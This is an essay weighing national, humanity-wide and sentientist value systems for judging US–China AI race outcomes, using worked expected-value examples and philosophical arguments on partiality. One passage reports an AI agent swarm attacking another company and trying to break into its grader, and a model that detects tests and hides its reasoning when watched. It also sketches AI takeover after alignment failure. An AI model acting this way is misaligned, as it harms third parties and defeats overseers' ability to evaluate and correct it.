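# Impartial and national value systems for judging AI futures, and whether it matters who holds power

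## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Advanced AI could change how long people live, how wealth is distributed and which governments can coerce others. People who argue over AI policy often agree on this but disagree about whether policy should serve the good of their own country, all humanity, or every being that can feel. A value system specifies whose good to serve and, on that basis, ranks possible futures from better to worse.

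In a hypothetical case, a government's companies build the most capable AI systems in the world, and a rival country is some months behind. The government can speed up its AI programme to stay ahead, or slow down and negotiate with the rival. Three advisers agree on every question of fact and accept the same forecast. They also agree that neither country, if it led, would protect farmed animals or AI systems able to feel. The numbers below are illustrative, and worth is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

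| Outcome | Chance if the government speeds up | Chance if it slows and negotiates | Worth to adviser A (own country first) | Worth to adviser B (all humans equally) | Worth to adviser C (all who can feel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country leads | 75% | 50% | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Rival leads | 10% | 45% | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| People lose control of AI | 15% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To score an option, each adviser multiplies the chance of every outcome by its worth and adds the results. Adviser A gets 78 for speeding up and 63.5 for slowing down, and recommends speed. Adviser B gets 84 and 90.5, and recommends negotiation because, on these numbers, humanity would lose little in a future led by the rival but everything in a loss of control. Adviser C gets 8.5 and 9.5, and tells the government that its choice matters very little compared with how either country would treat animals and machines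 that can feel.

These recommendations depend on the forecast as much as on the values. If speeding up carried a higher risk of losing control, and that added risk came out of the home country's chance of leading, adviser A would change her mind once the risk of losing control passed 29.5 percent, because her compatriots live in the world that the AI would take over.

Real advisers also disagree about the facts. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that fast competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US probably would not lose its lead by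 slowing down, because Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones. Some people want parts of both options. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and also that development must slow. A change of value system would not settle any of these disputes, because none of them is about whose good counts.

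### Three views of whose good counts

Adviser A holds the national view, which is that a country's policy may or should give extra weight to its own people's interests or its own values. The weaker form of this view permits the extra weight, and the stronger form requires it. Interests and values can also conflict. If a country grew richer under an arrangement that ended its elections, two people who hold the national view could disagree about whether the country had gained. Giving extra weight to one's own country is also compatible with giving some weight to others, so Adviser A could care a good deal about foreigners and still rank the options as she does.

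Adviser B holds the humanity-wide view that every person's interests count equally, whatever their country. People who hold this view can still trust some governments more than others. Someone who cares equally about a farmer in Henan and a nurse in Ohio may still want the United States to win if she expects both to live better as a result.

Adviser C holds the sentientist view that the interests of every being able to feel count, including those of animals and any sentient AI. A sentientist need not believe that present AI systems feel anything, only that if one did, its interests would count. She also need not give a mouse the same weight as a person, and some sentientists weight beings by how much they can feel.

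It is often hard to tell which view lies behind a slogan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Someone who holds the national view could say this out of concern for Americans, but so could someone who holds the humanity-wide view, if they thought people everywhere, including Chinese citizens, would fare worse. The two would disagree only when a policy helped Americans but did greater harm to everyone else.

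### Control, advantage and lock-in

The controller is the person, group, state or AI system whose decisions determine how advanced AI is used. This includes a controller that nobody chose.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* reproduces the writer Dan Wang's account of how a country might get one. The country's AI might cripple a rival's military command by cyberattack, or it might improve itself so quickly that the country's scientific lead became impossible to close.

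It is unclear whether AI would give anyone such a lead. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Wang is sceptical, arguing that Chinese laboratories would probably follow American ones closely, so the advantage would have to be decisive at once. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very capable AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike, because nobody could test the attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, disconnected systems and other ways of delivering its weapons. His argument counts against conquest, but not against a great economic advantage. Karl Mueller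 adds, in the same volume, that leaders act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first.

Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that later generations cannot practically undo. It can occur without decisive advantage, and decisive advantage can occur without it, though people often confuse the two. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was an enormous advantage but lasted only four years. Several states of equal strength, meanwhile, could write a bad rule into the institutions and machines that govern everyone, and nobody afterwards might be able to remove it. Lock-in raises the stakes because a mistake lasts as long as the arrangement does.

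### Why the winner may not matter

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers intend. An aligned system is not necessarily a good one, since a cruel government could own an AI that did exactly what the government wanted. But if alignment fails badly enough in a powerful enough system, the AI takes control instead of the winner of the race, and it no longer matters which country trained it.

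Let *m* be the chance that alignment fails in this way whoever wins, *H* the value of a future that the home country controls, and *R* the value of one that the rival controls. Failure is equally bad under either winner, so it cancels, and a home victory is worth (1 − *m*)(*H* − *R*) more than a rival victory. In the table, *H* − *R* is 70 points for adviser A and 10 for adviser B. If *m* is one half, these differences fall to 35 and 5, and if *m* is 1, both are zero.

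The formula assumes that both countries run the same risk of failure, but they may not. As Amodei says, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. So which country wins can matter a great deal before a failure, because it affects *m*, and not at all afterwards.

Developers have already seen small-scale failures. In July 2026 a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets and that they also tried to break into the program grading their work. The damage was minor, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same inclinations. Testing may not give warning of this. According to Rodriguez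 (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's model Astra recognised around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of alignment, though it is not evidence of misalignment.

### Four comparisons that people confuse

"Does it matter who wins?" can mean at least four things.

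The question can be about a small lead or a large one. A marginal difference in power is a modest shift in the balance between groups that each keep substantial power, such as from 50 to 55 percent. People call both this and a decisive strategic advantage "being ahead," though the second is far larger. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The value of a lead depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If the first country whose models can build their successors unaided gains a permanent advantage, a lead of a few months is large. If the effects arrive gradually, the same lead may matter little, and *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks advocates of racing what they would do with a lead of a year or two while their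 rivals caught up. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that a country can finish a race ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if it had never started one.

A second comparison keeps the size of the lead fixed and changes only which state holds it. Would the world go better if the United States or China held a given amount of power? Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for AI. *China won't win the AI race* grants that a Chinese victory would probably make the world more authoritarian, but asks whether a victory by someone else would make it less authoritarian. Comparing the two states requires evidence about how each has actually used power, and the answer may be different for a five-point shift than for world domination.

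Someone could know which country won and still know little about how many people share the power. Concentration of power means that very few people can decide for everyone else. An American victory could leave AI under an elected government that courts and a legislature can check, under a president's inner circle, or under the executives of one company. Peace between the rivals would not necessarily prevent concentration either. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Such a cartel might make war less likely while giving fewer people control over more decisions.

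The last distinction is between human control and AI control. A misaligned system could seize control suddenly, or people could lose it gradually by handing over decisions to systems that do the work better, until no human could take those decisions back. The loss would affect the citizens of every country, although holders of the three views may assess it differently. A sentientist's assessment would depend partly on whether the AI could feel.

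The same future can look good on some of these comparisons and bad on others. Suppose the United States and China merged their AI programmes under a council of twenty officials. Neither country would lead and humans would be in control, but very few people would hold power.

### The rivalry in December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States leads China by months in model quality and by a wide margin in computing power. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports researchers' estimates of a lead of roughly six months, close to the seven-month average that ChinaTalk cites from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times the computing power of the Chinese ones, and that China gets 24 percent of its AI computing power by renting chips abroad and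 22 percent from smuggled chips. A US rule introduced in November requires foreign data centres to obtain an American licence before they lease significant Nvidia computing power to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can reach. It estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would widen the gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold, while a more transactional policy would let it narrow to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. In September the two governments agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi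 urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that by early December Beijing was protesting against the chip controls and Alibaba was training its next flagship model on its own chips.

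### The order of the judgement

A judgement on the choice between speeding up and negotiating takes six steps:

1. Choose whose interests count, and with what weight.
2. Decide whether unequal power is bad in itself or only because of what its holders do with it.
3. Estimate how much the outcome depends on who the controller is. If alignment fails whoever wins, or if every likely controller would use AI in much the same way, the answer is "very little".
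4. Compare the real candidates for control on their records and institutions, keeping the size of the lead and the number of power holders separate from the choice of state.
5. Calculate, by giving each option its chances and each outcome its worth, and find the values at which the preferred option changes.
6. Draw the policy conclusions, and mark which of them hold on all three views and which need one view in particular.

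## Whether a country may put its own people first

Adviser A gave 100 points to a future in which her own country leads and 30 to one in which the rival does. If a critic asked why she scored the second future so much lower, she could give three different answers. People who defend national AI policies often switch between these answers without noticing.

She could answer with any of three claims. The interests claim is that her government owes more to its citizens than to other people, so a gain to a citizen should count for more than the same gain to a foreigner. The values claim is that her country's values are better for everyone, foreigners included, so the world does better when her country leads. The trusteeship claim is that the government is its citizens' agent, much as a lawyer is a client's, and must act for them whatever an impartial observer would prefer.

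The values claim favours one country, but it gives nobody extra weight, so someone who holds the humanity-wide view could accept it. Anyone who says their country should win for the good of humanity must therefore change sides if the evidence shows that a rival's lead would be better for humanity. Suppose Adviser A learned that people everywhere would, taken together, live better and more freely if the rival led. If she relies on the values claim, she now has to support the rival. If she relies on the interests claim, she can reply that her compatriots would still lose.

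The values claim justifies racing only if the country's values are better for people in general, its lead spreads those values or keeps worse ones out, and the good this does exceeds the harm and risk of getting ahead. A later comparison of the two countries' records addresses whether American values would do better than Chinese ones. The second condition is easier to overlook. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Bill Drexel (2026) quotes the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wants to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". Drexel shares the aim but doubts that a technical lead would achieve it. He points out that American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, yet the Chinese government turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance with American companies' help. He thinks that cheap Chinese systems could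 spread around the world while American companies kept a slight lead in quality.

The internet is only one case, and a much larger lead in AI might be harder to neutralise. But Drexel's example shows that "we must win" and "our values must prevail" are separate goals that might need separate policies.

The trusteeship claim is the easiest to accept and perhaps the easiest to overuse. It explains why a finance minister may not give the treasury to a foreign charity he admires, but not why he may do something to foreigners that his citizens could not rightly do themselves. If I may not poison my neighbour's well, hiring somebody to do it for me does not make it permissible. A government acting for its citizens may show whatever partiality they have a right to, but no more. It also has to find out what they want. If most citizens would accept slower growth to spare foreigners a serious danger,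 a government that raced ahead in their name would be serving them badly.

### What compatriots might owe one another

So the interests claim needs its own justification. Thomas Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality* (1997), asks whether caring more about one's own nation is like favouring one's family or like favouring one's race. Most people think that parents may, and should, care more about their own children than about strangers, but condemn someone who cares more about members of his own race.

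The Israeli philosopher Yael Tamir argues in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) that people understand who they are partly through their nation, and that their sense of belonging together creates obligations among them, even if they never agreed to any or did each other favours. This fits how people often feel proud or ashamed of what their country did before they were born, and respond differently to a flood at home than to one abroad.

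But a sense of belonging is very easy to create. McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* describes experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. This was enough to make them favour other supposed overestimators, even when the information was false. Racists also feel that they belong together. Tamir could reply that a nation matters far more in people's lives than a tendency to overestimate dots, which is surely right. But then partiality would be justified by what the nation does in people's lives rather than by the feeling of belonging.

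David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, sets three conditions for members of a group to owe one another special duties: the group must be valuable in itself, it must not rest on injustice, and the duties must be integral to the relationship. Friendship is an easy case, because somebody who would do no more for you than for a stranger is not your friend. Miller thinks that nations also meet the conditions, because national identity is valuable in itself and helps people govern themselves democratically and pursue social justice together.

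*A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* reports an obvious objection from the philosopher Nils Holtug, who allows that special duties might make sense in a small community where people meet face to face, but observes that nobody has personal relations with more than a tiny fraction of a nation. Miller does not need personal acquaintance if shared institutions can also ground special duties. But the more he relies on institutions, the less his case resembles friendship, and the less obvious it is that the duties depend on nationality instead of, say, paying taxes in the same place.

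Hurka's own proposal handles this better. As Jeremy Davis (2021) summarises it in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, people who have done good together, or suffered evil together, have reason to care more about one another, and the reason grows with how much they interacted and how much good they produced. Compatriots interact very little compared with a married couple, but together they may have produced a great deal of good by building courts, schools and a health service. Members of a race have usually done nothing together as members of that race, unless they have resisted oppression. The proposal therefore supports national partiality, though a weaker form than partiality within a family.

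However, people in different countries can also share a history. Dutch engineers build the machines that print advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make the chips, and researchers from China and India work in American laboratories. If special ties come from doing good together, an American developer has one to all of these people, and perhaps a weaker one to a compatriot who contributed nothing to the industry. A defender of the interests claim can accept this, but must then give extra weight to some foreigners too.

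McMahan ends up with a more modest account, in which compatriots owe one another fair play because each benefits from what the others contribute. They also owe the nation gratitude for their language, their education and much else, just as children can owe gratitude to unremarkable parents. On this account, one reason to help a compatriot is that it helps the nation flourish, and people can act on this gratitude without believing their nation is better than any other.

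### Goodin's lifeguard

Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, disagrees with all of these arguments about the source of the duties, which he thinks derive from general duties that everyone has. When hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, each of them has a duty to help, but if they all rushed in they would get in each other's way and more people might drown. So people appoint a lifeguard, whose special duty to rescue swimmers gets all its moral force from the duty everybody already had. Similarly, hospital patients do better with a doctor of their own than with an equal share of every doctor's time.

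Goodin argues that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that the world fulfils them better by making each government responsible for its own citizens. He calls the apparent special duties to compatriots "distributed general duties". On his view, a government that looks after its own people first is doing its share of a job that belongs to all of humanity.

This supports the trusteeship claim, but only under conditions that its defenders rarely mention. Goodin compares governments to lawyers, who may argue as hard as they can for their clients only if everyone has a lawyer. Refugees have no state to represent them, so all states are jointly responsible for them. If a state has too few resources to look after its people, other states must help it or resources must be redistributed among states. Goodin thinks responsibility for people is currently assigned to states so poorly that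 putting compatriots first is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong.

His condition is awkward for AI policy. If two governments can largely determine how fast the most capable systems develop, then someone in Malawi has a government that is nominally their advocate but has no say in the matter. The US and Chinese governments therefore cannot justify pushing as hard as possible for their own citizens by saying that everyone else has a government too.

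Defenders of Miller or Tamir will feel that Goodin has things backwards, since people do not usually want their own government for administrative convenience. Goodin can partly allow for this, because if people look after one another more willingly within nations, that is a good reason to draw borders around nations. But suppose a world agency could serve everybody exactly as well as their own governments do. Goodin has to say that compatriots would then owe one another nothing extra. Miller can say that they still would, and I suspect most people's intuitions are on his side, though intuitions about world agencies are weak evidence.

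### Three critics of national partiality

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains probably the best-known argument against putting compatriots first. Singer argues that you should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes, and that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries have the same kind of duty to starving strangers abroad. His argument is strongest where needs are very unequal. If an AI tutor would slightly improve a rich child's schooling but give a poor child in another country her only schooling, Singer would not consider the rich child's nationality a reason to serve the rich child first.

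*Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes the conflict between equality and special responsibilities through the case of a person with scarce resources who must choose between someone close to him and a needier stranger. Equality favours the stranger, but it is hard to see what a special responsibility is if it never gives priority to those who are close. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for a middle position, in which special responsibilities matter in their own right without cancelling what we owe to everybody.

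In *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* (1994), Martha Nussbaum calls nationality an accident of birth and says our first allegiance should be to humanity. She still accepts people giving special attention to those around them, for the same reason that parents should raise their own children instead of dividing their attention among all the children in the world. *Crisis Nationalism* (Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues, 2021) therefore groups her with Goodin. On both views, a government may favour its citizens only while this is a good way of serving everyone.

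In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge is willing to suppose that compatriots come first when a government is handing out help, but he denies that this reduces the duty not to harm foreigners. He argues that rich countries uphold international rules that foreseeably keep people poor, such as those that let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name. His critics reply that poverty often has domestic causes and that several countries grew rich under the same rules. They may be right about poverty, but Pogge's distinction between declining to help and doing harm still holds, and it matters a great deal for AI, where a decision in one country can change the risks that everybody faces.

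### From spending to risk and domination

McMahan uses the family to show how much partiality is permissible. A mother may buy her son an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. If she cannot save everybody from a danger, she may save her own child instead of two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child for organs that would save two of her own. Partiality is most permissible when we give benefits, less so when we prevent harm, and least when we cause it. Since compatriots are not as close as family, McMahan expects even stricter limits for nations.

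Putting citizens first is therefore easy to justify in public spending. Goodin quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who held that a state may be guided by its own citizens' welfare when deciding how to use its own money. This clearly allows a government to build computing centres for its own hospitals or retrain its own workers.

Even here, partiality has a limit when a good is scarce and people's lives depend on it. Beaton and colleagues discuss the Covid-19 pandemic, when rich countries with 14 percent of the world's population secured 53 percent of the most promising vaccines, and the US government bought three months of the world's supply of the antiviral drug remdesivir. They argue that partiality becomes hard to defend if it denies other countries an equivalent chance to obtain life-saving goods, worsens existing injustice, or depends on an unfair advantage. The same test could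 apply to a drug that an AI system designed, or to computing power if it were scarce.

Risk is much harder to justify. Miller divides the duty to respect human rights into four parts, which carry very different weight when they conflict with duties at home. One part, the duty not to violate rights, requires strict impartiality even if compatriots would gain from a violation. So Miller, a leading defender of national partiality, agrees with Pogge on this point.

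Goodin goes further and argues that states must in some ways be more careful with foreigners than with their own people. A state may conscript its citizens but not foreigners, and it may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property but not property across the border. His most useful example is the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that capped a civilian reactor operator's liability for an accident at 560 million dollars. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, the cap would not have limited Canadian victims' claims under international law. If shared nationality strengthened every duty, we would expect the opposite pattern. One explanation is that citizens accept burdens in return for shared benefits, and foreigners never joined that arrangement.

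In the example of the three advisers, speeding up raised the chance that people lose control of AI from 5 to 15 percent. If the home country is the United States, about 96 percent of the people who would bear that extra risk are foreigners. They had no vote on the decision and may not share in the benefits. This resembles the example of the reactor in Detroit, except that the risk extends to everyone in the world.

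A rule against imposing any risk on foreigners would be too strict, because it would forbid nearly everything a country does, including running an airline or burning coal. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on its size and on what foreigners get in return. An extra ten percentage points of catastrophe risk is far larger than the risk from running an airline.

The best argument for allowing more comes from Hurka. He imagines an attacker whose victim can be saved only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. A stranger may not throw it, but Hurka thinks the victim's father may, because he is not aiming at the bystander and may show his daughter some preference. Likewise, a nation at war may give its own civilians some preference over enemy civilians whom it will kill as a side effect. Loss of control over AI would also be a side effect, so perhaps a government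 may discount the danger to foreigners in the same way.

Some philosophers object that compatriots get no such priority in ordinary emergencies. Davis defends national partiality in war by limiting it to certain settings. If passengers from many countries survive a plane crash on a desert island, he thinks none of them has a special reason to share scarce supplies with a compatriot. In his view, a navy ship may rescue its own nationals first because the navy is an institution that compatriots share, but a fishing boat with a crew of the same nationality may not. Government AI policy also works through shared institutions, so on Davis's account partiality can apply there.

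But Hurka's father is saving his daughter from an attacker, while a country that accepts extra risk to become richer is not defending anybody. If a rival were about to use AI for conquest, the analogy would have some force, but it would still have to be shown that "some preference" justifies endangering several billion bystanders. So the argument needs good evidence of an attack, and fear of falling behind is not evidence of one.

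These philosophers are even further from defending lasting domination of foreigners. Tamir and Miller value self-government for every nation, so they cannot consistently permit one nation to end it for the rest. Beaton and colleagues trace another family of arguments to Michael Blake and others. In these arguments, a state restricts its citizens' freedom by coercing them, and so owes them a justification that it does not owe to outsiders. But a state that used AI to coerce foreigners permanently would owe them that justification too, and could no longer treat them as outsiders. Goodin considers whether a poor state might volunteer to become a rich one's colony. He says his theory would support this only if the colonised people had no strong interest in their autonomy and the coloniser truly served them, and he suspects that at least one of these conditions would fail. Whether domination is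 wrong even when the rulers are kind is a separate question, discussed later.

### How much extra weight is needed

Suppose a policy benefits each of 340 million citizens by 1 unit and harms each of 7.9 billion foreigners by 0.1 units. The citizens gain 340 million units and the foreigners lose 790 million, so if everyone counts equally, the policy makes the world worse by 450 million units.

Now let a citizen's unit count *w* times as much as a foreigner's. The policy passes if

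340 million × *w* > 790 million,

which means that *w* must be greater than about 2.3. If a citizen counts twice as much as a foreigner, the policy fails by 110 million units. If a citizen counts three times as much, it passes by 230 million. Someone can therefore be quite partial to her compatriots and still have to reject a policy that is good for every one of them.

The totals don't depend on how a loss arises. If each foreigner loses 0.1 units because a new medicine reaches them a year later, Adviser A could use a weight of 3 and cite Miller or Hurka in support. The expected loss is also 0.1 units if each foreigner instead faces a new one in 10,000 chance of losing something worth 1,000 units, such as their life. But Miller's strictness about harm means, at the least, that citizens' gains get no extra weight when they depend on imposing this kind of risk on foreigners, so *w* goes back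 to 1 and the policy fails. If the risk violated foreigners' rights, he might reject the policy whatever the totals were. An adviser who wants to use a weight therefore has to say what kind of loss she is applying it to.

The result also depends on the size of the country. If the policy had the same effects per person but the beneficiaries were China's 1.4 billion citizens, they would gain 1.4 billion units, the other 6.8 billion people would lose about 680 million, and the policy would pass on equal weights. A country of 10 million people would need to count its citizens about 82 times as much as foreigners for the same policy to pass. The weight at which a policy passes doesn't measure how patriotic its supporters are, because it depends only on the policy and the population.

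Small errors in the forecast can matter as much as the philosophy. If each foreigner lost 0.04 units instead of 0.1, the American policy would pass even with foreigners and Americans counted equally. Two advisers who seem to disagree about the worth of foreigners might differ only in their forecasts, by a few hundredths of a unit.

### Which claims real texts make

Five texts from the AI debate show how the claims mix in practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in 2024. The US government published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan a few days later. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* appeared in 2026.

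| Text | Interests claim | Values claim | Trusteeship claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Secondary | Main argument | Slight |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Slight | Main argument | Absent |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Slight | Main argument for keeping authoritarian states from being first | Absent |
| America's AI Action Plan | Main argument | Secondary | Assumed throughout |
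| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Not stated | Not stated | Implied for every state |

Aschenbrenner wants America to lead mostly because he fears a dictator with superintelligence and wants freedom and democracy to survive. He also suggests sharing the peaceful benefits with other countries. His language of national security can make him sound as if he is putting Americans first, but a reader in Brazil could accept every step of his argument. She could also reject his conclusion if she thought the race itself was the greater danger to her.

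Amodei's 2024 essay is an even clearer example of the values claim. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they support its strategy. This partly answers Drexel's objection, because it explains how a lead might spread values instead of assuming that it will. In 2026 he argued for slowing down and for keeping authoritarian states from being first, and he defended both as good for humanity. He runs a company that would profit from an American lead, which is a good reason to check his evidence carefully but does not make his argument a national one.

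America's AI Action Plan is closer to a plain interests claim. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, counts more than 90 federal actions in it, all aimed at "winning". The plan promises Americans economic and military benefits from global dominance and puts American workers near the centre of its policy. It also makes some of the values claim, for instance by calling for AI systems that protect free speech and reflect American values. Scott objects that AI has no finish line and that a system trained by and for Californians is unlikely to work as well in Cameroon. The second objection is a serious problem for someone who says that American AI is best for the world, but an official who relies on the interests claim can reply that the aim was never to serve Cameroon.

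Read literally, China's plan is meant for all of humanity, and it makes none of the three claims for China. It says AI could become an international public good, gives the United Nations a leading role and promises help for developing countries. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty, which leaves each government to look after its own people. That is close to Goodin's division of labour, but without his demand that every person have a competent protector.

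There are reasons to be cautious about taking this universal language literally. Scott notes that China presents its open AI models as inclusive while using them to shape technical standards and reduce its dependence on American technology. Drexel points out that Chinese regulations require advanced AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", which is hard to reconcile with letting every people choose its own. This doesn't prove that the language is insincere, since a policy can help both China and other countries. Better evidence would come from what governments do when national and foreign interests conflict, for example whether Beijing would release a model that helped poor countries but hurt Chinese companies, or whether Washington would back an arrangement that protected democracy abroad but put Americans out of work.

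## Giving equal weight to every human, or to every sentient being

Advisers B and C give their compatriots no extra weight, so they do not have to explain what is special about a nation. But counting everyone equally does not settle how to weigh a large gain for some people against a smaller loss for others, whether people who may never be born count, or who "everyone" includes.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of impartiality in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He wrote that from "the point of view of the universe", one individual's good is no more important than another's. Suppose that in one future a million Americans live well and a million Nigerians live badly, and that in another their positions are reversed but everything else is the same. An impartial judge ranks the two futures equally. Adviser A ranks one above the other, and the arguments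 for national partiality are meant to show that this is permissible.

Under Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, equally strong interests count equally in everyday decisions, whoever has them. This can require treating people differently. For example, a doctor with one dose of morphine should give it to the patient in more pain.

The veil of ignorance represents impartiality as choosing a society without knowing who in it you will be. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that you should assume an equal chance of being each person, and so pick the society with the highest average welfare. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that people behind the veil would have no probabilities to work with. He thought they would choose institutions that make the worst-off as well off as possible. Harsanyi objected that this lets one very unlikely misfortune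 outweigh enormous benefits to everyone else.

We cannot use the veil of ignorance to decide who should stand behind it. Rawls applied it to the members of a single society and left animals outside his theory of justice. Other philosophers have since put all of humanity behind the veil, and some have added animals. The veil can therefore make a judgement fair among those already included, but advisers A, B and C disagree about whom to include.

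### Impartial rules that disagree

Impartial people who agree on whom to count can still choose different futures. The table shows how three imaginary futures score under four rules, all of which pass the test of swapping people's places.

| Rule | 5 billion people at 100, 5 billion at 20 | 10 billion people at 55 | 100 billion people at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | **60** | 55 | 10 |
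| Welfare of the worst-off | 20 | **55** | 10 |
| Total welfare, in billions | 600 | 550 | **1,000** |
| Total relative to a critical level of 15, in billions | **450** | 400 | −500 |

In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) explains the last two rules. The total view adds up everybody's welfare, so it can favour a vast population whose lives are only slightly good. A critical-level view counts only each person's welfare above some positive level and subtracts any shortfall. With a critical level of 15, a world of 100 billion people who each have a welfare of 10 is worse than an empty one.

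The priority view, which Derek Parfit made well known in the 1990s, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. One simple version adds up the square roots of people's welfare. Under this version, the unequal future scores about 72 billion and the equal one about 74 billion, which reverses their ranking by plain totals. This could easily matter for AI policy, where one plan might make half the world very rich and another might make everyone comfortable.

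Whether to count future people causes even larger disagreements. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that aligned AI would end all death from disease and ageing as soon as it arrived. If only the 8.24 billion people alive today count, delaying it by a year is worthwhile when the delay reduces the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If 100 times as many people could live later, and never being born is as great a loss as dying, a reduction of less than 0.01 percentage points is enough. Two people who both hold the humanity-wide view could therefore disagree about slowing down more sharply than either disagrees with adviser A.

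### What humanity would want on reflection

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 charter adds that the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. This is much weaker than adviser B's view, though it sounds similar. Suppose one plan gives each of 340 million Americans 100 units of welfare and each of the other 7.9 billion people 1 unit, while another gives everyone 10. Both plans benefit all of humanity, but adviser B would choose the second because it produces 82.4 billion units in total, compared with 41.9 billion for the first.

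The mission also leaves open who decides what a benefit is. One of the most ambitious answers is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making superintelligent AI safe, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that such an AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box B would go against his decision but follow what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

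Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further alongside other people. If a man wants to kill an enemy but also wishes he were free of hatred, his extrapolated volition might not include the killing. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and act where the results agree.

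Yudkowsky's proposal differs from a majority vote in that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might block a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because a prediction about what distant versions of ourselves would want is a better reason to hold back than to push people towards something they cannot understand. If people's wishes proved too inconsistent to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely. If their extrapolated wishes agreed on a different system, that system could replace CEV. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to correct CEV so that the programmers' moral mistakes would not bind everyone for ever.

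In a later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky says that CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, and suggests it as something people could agree to attempt with their second. He compares it to a scientific method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might agree on a way of finding out what they would think if they knew more.

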